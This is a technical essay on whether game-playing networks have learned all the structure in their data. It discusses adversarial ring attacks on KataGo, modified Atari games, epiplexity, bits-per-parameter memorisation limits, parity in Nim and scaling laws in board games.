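The percentages don't show which defence is strongest, because the attackers trained for different lengths of time and the programs searched to different depths. More search made most attacks less successful. The attack that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network won 27 per cent when the network used 65,536 steps of search, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. The win rate of the separately trained attack on the nine-round version fell from 81 per cent to 4 per cent when the program's search rose from 512 to 4,096 steps.

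Every attack that Tseng and colleagues found against the later programs used some form of the ring, except the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but a human who understands one can defend against the others with little extra difficulty. KataGo had trained on many examples but still hadn't learned a rule that covered them all.

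KataGo's developer suggested that its network uses a local rule to evaluate whether a group is safe, that this rule fails on large groups, and that the network's design might be the cause. The vision transformer has a different design and also lost, which is evidence against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because playing an opponent with the same strengths and habits does little to make a program explore positions that both evaluate incorrectly.

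So new positions clearly help in Go, but training on each batch has mostly fixed the weaknesses in that batch. Training on a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and that most of the computing power went into finding new attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender.

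### Atari games with one thing changed

Atari video games are closer to the case of a network with a top score, because some of them have a fixed maximum. According to Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), programs with hundreds of millions of frames of practice now score around or above the best reported human results in most of the games.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether such programs, trained only on the original games, could play slightly different versions. They altered values in the game's memory while it ran to change a colour, remove an enemy or hold an object still. An earlier version of their tool for making these changes, *HackAtari* (2024), offered 50 variations on 16 games, and by 2025 there were more than 224. The researchers mostly chose changes that should make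 a game easier, or at least no harder.

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first side to 21 points wins. One experiment changed the game so that the opponent's paddle stood still whenever the ball was travelling away from it. This should make the game easier to win, but a standard program called DQN went from winning by an average of 19 points to losing by 15.

The cause seems to be that the program relies on a shortcut. In the original game, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had shown that trained programs use this paddle to decide where to move their own. Once it stops following the ball, its height is no longer a reliable guide.

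In Boxing, a program trained with PPO, a common policy gradient method, scored 99 out of a possible 100, but its score fell to −1 when the researchers coloured its boxer red. In Kangaroo, the player has to climb to a baby kangaroo while monkeys attack. The same method averaged about 13,500 points in the original game and zero after the researchers removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, even though nothing then blocked the player's way to the baby. According to Blüml and colleagues, programs trained on this game favour fighting enemies over rescuing the baby.

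To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers also tested more than 120 people, each on one game. After briefly practising the original, people improved on 13 of the 15 altered games. The exceptions were Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze.

Some programs handled some of the changes. IMPALA, which uses a larger network, still beat the lazy opponent at Pong, by 6 points compared with 9 before. It averaged above expert human level across the altered games, but its score fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Programs that received a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw picture coped well with new colours, but their scores dropped sharply after most changes to the gameplay. A few changes raised scores. For example, several programs scored much higher at Star Gunner when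 the flying enemies stood still.

More practice at ordinary Pong is unlikely to remove the shortcut. As long as the opponent's paddle follows the ball, a network can score as well by watching the paddle as by watching the ball, so it isn't rewarded for switching. It would be rewarded for switching in games where the paddle doesn't follow the ball. Blüml and colleagues didn't train on the altered games, so their results don't show how much practice the programs would need, or whether they would then handle a change they hadn't practised.

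### The reply that these games were not solved

A defender of the claim can reply that none of these networks had reached the point the claim describes. The five-heap Nim program still misjudged about a tenth of all positions. KataGo also had weak spots, as Wang and colleagues expected in a game as complex as Go. Its evaluations are still changing even on a 9×9 board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books Update* (2026) left most of the drawn lines unchanged but considerably changed the evaluations of some side lines.

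For Nim and Go, this reply is correct. The Atari results are harder to dismiss this way. If the defender says that Boxing with a red boxer is a different game, the claim covers only the original screen and colours, and a top score there shows very little about what the network can do elsewhere.

The reply also creates a problem in Nim and Go. If the claim applies only after a network has learned the correct move in every position, the training score can't show that the claim applies. The experimenter needs an answer key, or at least an opponent that searches for mistakes.

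Both are easy to provide in a game as small as tic-tac-toe. It has 4,520 legal positions, excluding finished games, and a training program can start games from each of them against an opponent that never makes a mistake. Every $d(s)$ is then above zero, so a perfect expected score implies optimal play in every position. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so no training program can start games from all of them, and the network has to get nearly all of them right by generalising from the few it has seen.

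## What "all the information in the training data" can mean

A defender of the claim can argue from the training data instead of the score. On this argument, a game's rules never change, so its training data contains a fixed amount of information, and a network that has absorbed all of it has nothing left to learn. Whether this is right depends on how we measure information. By the two classical measures, even chess contains almost none, so the argument is true but useless. In January 2026 researchers proposed a measure that counts only the information a learner with limited computing power can extract from the data. With this measure, experiments can at least partly test the claim.

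### Entropy and the shortest program

Claude Shannon's measure, from 1948, depends on probabilities. An outcome with probability $P(x)$ carries $\log_2 1/P(x)$ bits of information, so unlikely outcomes carry more. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is the average,

$$H(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big].$$

Suppose a computer picks one of the 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe uniformly at random. The entropy of its choice is about 18 bits. The entropy of the result alone is about 1.46 bits, because there are only three possible results and X wins just over half of the games. Anything certain has an entropy of zero, including the fact that perfect play ends in a draw, even for someone who hasn't worked this out yet.

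Kolmogorov complexity does without probabilities. For a string of symbols $x$, it is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

where $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer and $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program. A million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the flips themselves. Changing the programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant, whatever the string.

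On both measures, computation adds next to nothing. Let $W$ be something one wants to know, $X$ some data about it, and $Y$ anything that a computer works out from $X$ alone. The data processing inequality is

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the average uncertainty about the other. If a camera failed to record a number plate, no amount of sharpening will bring it back. The corresponding rule for programs is $K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$ for some constant $c$, because one way to print $f(x)$ is to produce $x$ first and then apply $f$.

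### The answer table for tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to write out in full. Each of its 5,478 positions is a win, a draw or a loss, so a table of their values takes $5{,}478 \times \log_2 3$, or about 8,700 bits, just over a kilobyte. Rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value, so one entry can cover all the rotations and reflections of a position. That leaves 765 entries, which take about 1,200 bits.

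The alternative is to write down the computation that works backwards from finished games. In Python it can look like this:

```python
L=(0,1,2),(3,4,5),(6,7,8),(0,3,6),(1,4,7),(2,5,8),(0,4,8),(2,4,6)
T={}
def v(b,p):
 T[b]=-p if any(b[i]==b[j]==b[k]==-p for i,j,k in L) else p*max([p*v(b[:i]+(p,)+b[i+1:],-p) for i in range(9) if b[i]==0],default=0)
 return T[b]
v((0,)*9,1)
```

`L` lists the eight winning lines, and `v` computes the value of board `b` when it is player `p`'s turn, with 1 for X and −1 for O. When the program has finished, `T` contains all 5,478 positions and their values. The program has about 240 characters, or roughly 1,900 bits at eight bits per character. That is more than the 1,200 bits of the smaller table, but nobody can use the smaller table without extra code that lists the positions and matches each one to its family. The program needs no such help. (At this size,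 the choice of programming language also makes a real difference to the count.)

Most of the program states the rules, and the part that solves the game is only a few dozen characters long. By Kolmogorov's measure, the double threat, the right reply to a corner opening and everything else about tic-tac-toe strategy add almost no information to the rules. A network that plays perfectly has extracted all of this information, but the rules contained it before training began. We therefore can't use this measure to decide whether a network still has something to learn, because it doesn't distinguish a perfect player from a beginner who has read the rules.

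### Where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show how odd this is. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is a short program that uses no human games. Even its random choices can come from a pseudorandom generator, which computes random-looking numbers from a short starting value. The training run is then a fixed computation with a short description, and the Kolmogorov complexity of the trained weights can't be much larger than the length of that description. Yet the networks have tens of millions of parameters and play chess at a superhuman level.

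The number of parameters is weaker evidence than it looks. Finzi and colleagues themselves warn that storing a network's weights can greatly overstate the information in them. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes a way to compress trained networks to a size that doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and reports far smaller sizes than earlier methods. The better evidence is that someone who has only the rules and the training program still needs thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips to produce a strong player.

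Perfect chess also has a short description. The program for tic-tac-toe would solve chess if it were given the rules of chess and enough time, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the paper, makes a similar point about all the theorems that Lean, a program for checking proofs, can verify in finite time. A short program can produce them all by going through every possible string of text and keeping the ones that Lean accepts. By Kolmogorov's measure, the theorems therefore contain hardly any structure, but no mathematician could work that way.

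Another older measure, called sophistication, was meant to count only the structure in a string, leaving out its randomness. It too assumes unlimited computing time, so a perfect chess strategy also counts as simple by this measure.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") as the amount of structure, in bits, that an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. An observer is any program or network that tries to predict the data.

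Suppose one person wants to send a dataset $X$ to another in as few bits as possible. The sender can first send a program $P$ that gives a probability to every possible dataset, and then send the actual data in a code based on those probabilities, which takes about $\log_2 1/P(X)$ bits. The average total is

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big].$$

A longer program is worth sending only if it predicts the data well enough to save more bits than it costs. Now allow only programs that finish within a time limit $T$, and let $P^*$ be the one with the smallest total. The two terms then have separate names:

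$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P^*(X)\big].$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random to an observer with that much time.

Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every sequence the same probability and all the bits go into the second term, $H_T$. A pattern such as 010101 is low on both. The time limit matters for pseudorandom numbers. If a good generator turns a seed of 100 bits into a million bits, their Shannon entropy is at most 100 bits. But under standard assumptions in cryptography, no observer with a realistic time limit can predict them much better than coin flips. For such an observer, $H_T$ is therefore close to a million bits and $S_T$ is close to zero, so computation has created information, but almost all of it is random rather than structure the observer can learn.

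The time limit hardly matters for tic-tac-toe. The Python program searches about 550,000 boards, or fewer if it reuses values it has already computed, so anyone with enough compute to train a network can run it. The structure and apparent randomness in the whole answer table therefore total at most about 1,900 bits, when program length is measured in Python.

The figure of 1,900 bits applies to an observer that can run any program. A small network with a few layers can't carry out the search in a single pass from position to move, so it has to rely on patterns it can recognise directly. Finzi and colleagues mention that one can restrict the allowed programs to those that a given network can reach with a given training method. For an observer limited in this way, the shortest usable description of tic-tac-toe may be much longer.

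### Measuring it from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. In prequential coding, the simpler of their two methods, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first training example using the network's current probabilities. The length of this code equals the network's loss on that example, measured in bits. Both then train on the example in the same way, so their networks stay identical, and they move on to the next one. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network.

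To get the cost of the network alone, one subtracts what the same examples would cost with the trained network:

$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \big(\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i) - \log_2 1/P_M(Z_i)\big),$$

where $Z_i$ is an example, $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on that example, and $P_M$ is the final network. On a graph of the loss, this sum is the area under the curve and above the final loss.

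For example, suppose a network learns to predict the value of tic-tac-toe positions drawn at random. At first it gives each of the three values the same probability, so its loss is 1.58 bits per position. If the loss then falls in a straight line to zero over 2,000 positions, the area under the loss curve is about 1,580 bits. Further positions add nothing to the area, because the loss is already zero.

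If another network needs 20,000 positions to get there, its area is about 15,800 bits, nearly twice the size of the full answer table, even though it has learned no more than the faster network. The area from a single training run therefore depends partly on how slowly the network learned. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by training many networks of different sizes for different lengths of time and using the one with the shortest total code.

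They also say that the method is not rigorous. Each of the two quantities in the subtraction may be larger than the true minimum, so their difference may be too high or too low. And the argument doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would finish within the time limit.

Their stricter method, requential coding, uses a teacher network that trains on the real data and a student that learns from examples the teacher generates. At each step, the code needs only enough bits to cover the difference between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. This yields a real code for the student with a known running time, but it takes two to ten times as long to compute. The area method typically gives figures several times larger, although the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. Even the stricter figure may overstate what a network retains at the end of training because,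 according to *Requential Coding*, it includes information that the network picks up during training and later loses.

### Three rules of the same length

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1, and at every step a rule sets each cell's new value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits define a rule completely, and there are 256 rules. The team trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the state of a row of 64 cells 48 steps later.

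| Rule | What happened to the loss | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | fell quickly to its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | made no progress | close to zero | as high as possible |
| 54 | kept falling slowly | high | medium |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps, the row has moved 48 places to the right and the flips have cancelled out, so the network only has to learn to copy each cell from 48 places to its left. Rule 30 is just as short, but its results look random to these networks. Rule 54 produces partly predictable patterns, and larger networks with more training kept learning more of them.

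Kolmogorov complexity is nearly the same in all three cases, but a network has very different amounts to learn. The results also show that the slope of a loss curve alone isn't enough to tell how much a network has learned. The curve was flat for rule 15 because the networks had learned everything, and flat for rule 30 because they had learned nothing, although a program that applied the rule 48 times would have predicted every cell correctly.

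### The same chess games in two orders

Shannon's measure of information gives the same total for a dataset whichever part comes first, but the order can matter to a learner with limited computing time. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding the primes from their product is very hard, so a text that gives the product before the primes is much harder for such a learner to predict.

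Finzi and colleagues tested this with records of online chess games. One set of networks was trained on the moves of each game followed by the final board, and another on the final board followed by the moves. Predicting the board from the moves only requires keeping track of the pieces, whereas predicting the moves from the board requires working out how the game might have reached that position. The board-first networks ended with a higher loss but also a higher estimated epiplexity. There was no difference with very little compute.

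The team then trained networks of 10 million parameters further on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. Both kinds did equally well on hard chess puzzles, but the board-first network was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The network with the worse training loss had therefore learned something more useful from the same games.

At least part of the board-first network's advantage has a simpler explanation. Each example in the judging task is a board followed by the answer. The board-first network had always seen the board first and used it to predict what came next, whereas the moves-first network had only seen boards at the end. The advantage disappeared on the puzzles, which were presented as sequences of moves, a format closer to what both networks had practised.

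Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a network learns, and that this structure may be useless for a particular new task. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, call the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks "largely untested". They trained a separate language model on each of five kinds of text and compared the epiplexity with the average score on seven other tasks. The correlation was 0.88 (p = 0.05), which is encouraging but comes from only five points.

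Su and colleagues also used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose training text for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model averaged 43.3 per cent on ten tasks, compared with 42.8 using an existing selection method and 42.2 with no selection. A model about a tenth of the size averaged 39.5 per cent with the new method and 39.4 with the existing one. The evidence so far supports a modest link between epiplexity and performance in language models. For board games, the evidence comes mainly from the one chess experiment.

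### Learning more than the rules contain

A network sometimes has to learn skills that the program that generated its data never used. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols in which the probability of each symbol depended only on the one before it. They showed the network the probabilities that followed some of the symbols but hid the rest. The program drew from the full table of probabilities, while the network had to use the ones it could see and estimate the hidden ones from the sequence. The network's loss fell to a level that requires both skills. Epiplexity was higher when both were necessary than when all the probabilities were visible or all were hidden.

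A program can generate random games of tic-tac-toe by choosing free squares at random and checking for three in a row, without working out who is ahead. But a network trained on those games to predict the winner from a half-finished game needs to learn which positions are promising.

More compute can also reduce the amount of structure. Finzi and colleagues tested rule 54 again, this time over 64 steps, and compared two kinds of network. One predicted the final row directly, and the other wrote out every fourth row until it reached the final one. With less compute, direct prediction gave the shorter total code, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step method gave the shorter code, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped sharply.

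The researchers think direct prediction relies on a growing collection of patterns, such as small shapes that travel along the row and what happens when they collide, while a network with enough compute can apply the rule again and again, which takes a much shorter program. They infer this from the code lengths and describe it as likely. They also think such drops are uncommon in natural data, where the short program might be a simulation of the underlying physics.

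They see chess in the same way, with AlphaZero's network as the long program that runs in a reasonable time and exhaustive search as the short one that doesn't. They argue by analogy here, since they didn't measure AlphaZero's epiplexity. Nim shows more clearly that more information need not mean better play. The rule about even columns takes a few lines of code and is right in every position, whereas a lookup table for the seven-heap game needs 645,120 entries. A network that switched from memorised positions to the rule would contain less information and play better.

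### A version of the claim that can fail

The claim that "the network has extracted everything in its data" is therefore incomplete unless we specify the observer, the compute budget and the dataset. A reasonable version is that further training doesn't lower the loss on new examples, given this type of network, this much compute and this source of examples. Once the loss has levelled off, the curve adds no more area. If the loss falls again later, or if a different run within the same budget reaches a lower loss, the network had not yet extracted everything.

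In tic-tac-toe, the lowest possible loss is known. Each position has exactly one correct value, so the loss for predicting values can fall to zero, and any loss above zero on unseen positions means the network has missed some structure. If the network predicts moves instead, and the answer key picks at random among equally good ones, the minimum loss on the empty board is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. In Go, nobody knows the minimum, so a flat loss curve might resemble either rule 15 or rule 30.

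This version of the claim can fail even when the score is perfect, because the loss can keep falling after the network stops making mistakes. But much of the extra area may only reflect greater confidence in moves the network would have played anyway, so it doesn't prove a gain in capability.

For a dataset of fixed size, the theory partly supports the claim. Finzi and colleagues combined the area method with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In this model, epiplexity approaches a ceiling as compute grows without limit:

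$$S_\infty(X) = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\beta}\, \mathcal{D}^{\,1-\beta}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the size of the dataset, and $\beta$ and $D_0$ are constants that describe how quickly the loss falls with more data of that kind. For text, $\beta$ is about 0.285, so doubling the dataset raises the ceiling by about 64 per cent. According to this formula, a model would exhaust what it can learn from a fixed dataset only with unlimited compute. The formula also assumes a smooth curve, so it leaves out sudden late improvements such as grokking.

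The area method also assumes that every training example is new, which is rarely true for a small game. An experimenter with 4,000 tic-tac-toe positions will normally train on each of them many times. Su and colleagues point out that repeated passes break this assumption. The method counts a fall in loss as learned structure only because the network hasn't seen the examples before, and with repetition the network may have memorised the answers. The loss on held-out positions is then a better guide to what the network has learned, although it no longer gives a code length in bits.

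Self-play causes a different problem, because the data changes as the network improves. In AlphaZero-style training, a better network also makes the search better, so the moves the network is trained to imitate keep changing, and the loss can stay level while the play improves. The loss can also fall without much general learning, as it did in Zhou and Riis's seven-heap Nim program. Measuring what such a network has learned requires a fixed set of positions with known answers. Researchers have since measured epiplexity in self-play and used it to guide the generation of training data.

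Published reservations about epiplexity mostly concern its scope. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code. Similarly, an observer that has the tic-tac-toe program has almost nothing to learn from the answer table. Giving an observer only the rules of chess doesn't have this effect, because working out their consequences takes too long.

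*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a "static, in-principle quantity" that doesn't depend on how learning happens. It presents its own theory, about the unavoidable costs of learning in a limited time, as a complement. The distinction matters for a network whose training seems to have finished, because that network may not learn the remaining structure in its dataset even if another network could do so within the same budget. In Mei and colleagues' three-move example, only one of the two policies stalled on the second-best move.

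## How much a small network can hold

A network's results can level off because it already plays perfectly or because it is too small to learn more, and the two plateaus look the same on a graph. A larger network can't improve on perfect play. But when a network is too small, further training may not help it even though a larger network could still learn something from its games. A network that has stopped improving therefore hasn't necessarily learned everything in its data.

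A network may have too few weights to store what it needs, or too few layers to compute the right move in a single pass. Researchers have measured the storage limit more precisely than the computation limit.

### Bits per parameter

Experimenters measure how much a network can store by training it on random data. No part of the data can be predicted from the rest, so the network can only get it right by memorising it, and the experimenters know exactly how many bits there are to memorise.

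Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, generated sequences of 64 symbols, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a symbol carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. They trained transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on sets of different sizes. They measured how much a network had memorised of a sequence as 704 minus the number of bits needed to encode it using the network's own probabilities. The networks memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision didn't go into storage.

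Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies in English sentences for up to 20 million invented people, with random birth dates, universities, employers and so on. From each trained model's accuracy they calculated the smallest number of bits it must have stored. This was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times, so a network can seem full when it only needs more training.

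The figures for very small networks are lower. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer transformers. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.0 for an image classifier and 1.7 for a network that predicts time series. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest network that could learn every fact in a random table, with up to 40,000 exposures to each fact. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for tables of 1,560 facts or more, and 0.72 to 1.80 for tables of 780 facts or fewer. All these rates are minimums, because training may miss a setting of the weights that would store more.

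The answer table for tic-tac-toe takes about 8,700 bits, or about 1,200 if symmetric positions are counted once. Dividing these figures by three of the measured rates gives the following network sizes.

| Rate from | Bits per parameter | Parameters for the full table | Parameters with symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 2,400 | 340 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 4,300 | 610 |
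| Song and Ye | 0.785 | 11,000 | 1,500 |

A plain network with nine inputs, one hidden layer of 185 units and three outputs (win, draw or loss) has 2,408 parameters. With 26 hidden units it has 341, but someone would then have to turn every board to a standard orientation before feeding it to the network. The researchers measured these rates on other kinds of network, mostly transformers, so the sizes are only a rough guide.

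They are also rough because the tic-tac-toe table isn't random, and a network that finds a pattern doesn't need to store every entry the pattern covers. Basareh and colleagues tested this by adding regularities to their tables, such as relations that hold in both directions (if A is B's sibling, B is A's). From 360 facts upwards, the regular tables fitted into smaller networks than the random ones, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. When the team tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the regular tables needed networks as large as the random ones did.

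Song and Ye trained networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. With 113 numbers, half of all the division problems make a training set of 6,328 answers. Memorising them would take about 55,000 parameters at the rate Song and Ye measured. The smallest networks that learned the task had slightly fewer parameters than that, even though they also solved nearly all the problems in the half they had not seen.

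A count of bits therefore can't show that a network is too small for a game with regularities. It also can't show that a network is large enough, because some short rules are hard to compute.

### Parity and the number of layers

The winning rule in Nim fits in a sentence, so a lack of storage can't explain why Zhou and Riis's networks failed to learn it with seven heaps. *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024) offers an explanation from circuit complexity, the study of how many simple logical gates a computation needs.

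His proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and weights of fixed precision, in which the number of units grows no faster than some power of the input length. He shows that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, also with a fixed number of layers and a similar limit on size, can compute anything these networks can. By a well-known theorem, no circuits of this kind can compute parity for inputs of every length.

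A circuit in which a layer of AND gates feeds into one OR gate shows why. Suppose the circuit should output 1 when the input contains an odd number of ones. If an AND gate ignores one of the bits, then whenever it outputs 1, it still outputs 1 after that bit flips. The flip changes the parity, so the circuit is wrong on one of the two inputs. Every AND gate must therefore check every bit, so it outputs 1 for only a single input. For 20 bits, 524,288 inputs have an odd number of ones, and the circuit needs a gate for each.

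Adding layers reduces the number of gates needed to compute parity, but with any fixed number of layers, that number still grows faster than any power of the input length. Parity is easy to compute if the number of layers can grow with the input length. The circuit combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and after six rounds it has the parity of 64 bits.

Unlike an AND gate, a unit in a neural network can add up its inputs, so a network could in principle check whether the total is exactly 1, 3, 5 and so on. But the longer the input, the more precise the weights and thresholds have to be. Riis argues that training is too noisy to produce such precise thresholds, and that networks learn to count approximately instead. That works for questions like whether most of the bits are ones, but not for parity. If a network reads each of 20 bits correctly 95 per cent of the time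 and its errors are independent, it gets the parity right only 56 per cent of the time.

The theorem applies to inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out a particular network handling seven heaps or the nine squares of tic-tac-toe. The practical evidence comes from an experiment with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. Riis generated a million positions with all their winning moves labelled and used most of them to train a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. After 200 passes through the data, it still chose a winning move in only about 8 per cent of new positions, which is close to guessing. Another network with the same hidden layers, which was also given the position before the opponent's last move, reached 99.998 per cent.

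In these examples the columns of binary digits were always even before the opponent moved, so the network only needs to undo the last change. If the opponent reduces a heap from 5 (101) to 2 (010), all three columns become odd. Any move that changes all three again, such as reducing a heap from 4 (100) to 3 (011), is a winning reply. The network can find which columns to change by comparing one heap before and after the opponent's move, without counting across all 20.

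Every training position came with its winning moves, so missing answers did not cause the plateau at 8 per cent. A lack of storage is also an unlikely cause, because the extra input added only about 12 per cent more weights. But the comparison used only one width and one depth, so it doesn't show whether a deeper network could have learned to win from the current position alone.

The accuracy of the network with the extra input also plateaued, staying near 54 per cent for many passes before rising again with the same weights and the same data. Riis thinks the network was relying on a shortcut, because one of the columns was odd in about 54 per cent of the examples and the network could reach that accuracy by treating that column as odd every time.

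### Solutions that training rarely finds

Even when a network is large enough to represent a solution, training may not find it. A clear demonstration uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) worked out by hand the 25 weights of a network that predicts the game's next step perfectly. They then trained 64 networks of the same design, with random starting weights, on a million examples each. Only three learned the rule. When the hidden layers were three times as wide, more than half succeeded. For predictions two steps ahead, no network of the minimal size succeeded, and the layers had to be four times as wide before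 more than half did. For three steps or more, fewer than half succeeded even at 24 times the minimal width.

The starting weights made a large difference. The researchers took the starting weights of one successful network, flipped the sign of a single weight and trained again, and about 20 per cent of these runs failed. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an earlier paper from 2018, suggests why larger networks are more reliable. A large network contains many smaller ones, and training may succeed if just one of them happens to start with suitable weights. It found such subnetworks at 10 to 20 per cent of the original size or less, and they did far worse when they started again from new random weights.

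Changing the activation function, which each unit applies to the sum of its weighted inputs, can help a network learn without more width. Springer and Kenyon had used the common choice, which replaces negative sums with zero. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026), none of 16 minimal-size networks learned the rule with that function, but 15 of 16 did with one that squares the sum. A third function, which shrinks negative sums by an amount learned in training, succeeded in all 128 runs with only 23 trainable parameters.

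A tic-tac-toe network that is stuck at playing 95 per cent of positions correctly may still be large enough to learn the rest. An experimenter should at least try training it from several random starts before enlarging it.

### Board games and networks of many sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The 9×9 board is the largest on which an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly. The networks ranged from one layer with a single unit to eight layers of 1,024 units. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, had them play each other and gave them Elo ratings. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. Perfect play had a rating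 of zero.

Jones took the best rating that any network had reached at each amount of training compute. This compute frontier has a similar shape on every board. It starts flat at the level of random play, rises by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, then goes flat again at zero. Where the frontier rises, a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two-thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so the 9×9 board needs nearly 120,000 times as much as the 3×3. Even on the 9×9 board, training to almost perfect play took less than three hours on one graphics card.

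Perfect play has a known rating of zero, so a curve that flattens at zero has reached the highest rating the game allows, while one that flattens below zero has hit some other limit. In Go and chess, the rating of perfect play is unknown. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that when nobody knows the optimal strategy, measured playing strength may have no upper limit.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, isolated the effect of network size. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate parts of the board. The hidden layers were between 4 and 256 units wide. Every network had 10,000 training updates, and the researchers repeated each run six times. For two Connect Four networks with $N_1$ and $N_2$ parameters, the expected score of the first against the second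 was

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + (N_2/N_1)^{0.88}}.$$

A network with twice as many parameters as its opponent scores about 65 per cent. The exponent for Pentago was almost the same, at 0.87. In Connect Four, the trend held until the networks were within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, which means scoring about 49 per cent against it. Larger networks also played better than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions. The small networks had therefore stopped well short of perfect play.

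When compute is limited, the best network size grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.62, so with ten times the compute, the best network has about four times as many parameters. The best network for a given budget was still improving when the budget ran out. Training a larger network is therefore usually a better use of extra compute than training a small one until it stops improving. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also finds that the best model size follows a power law in training compute, as do the best batch size and learning rate.

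Larger networks don't always play better. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks of different sizes on Checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits. Ratings rose with size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks with different training settings got higher ratings, so the original networks hadn't reached perfect play. In both games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The larger networks fitted these positions better but got worse at the early positions, which matter more to the result.

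### Enlarging the network

The direct way to test whether a network is too small is to train a larger one with everything else fixed. If the larger network plays better on held-out positions, size limited the small one.

In tic-tac-toe, an experimenter could hold out some of the 765 families of positions and train a network with 32 hidden units on the rest until its held-out accuracy stops rising. They could then train two larger networks on the same positions, one with 128 units in the hidden layer, which mainly adds storage, and one with a second hidden layer, which adds another step of computation. Each design would need several runs from different random starting weights because, as in the Game of Life, a single run may fail through bad luck.

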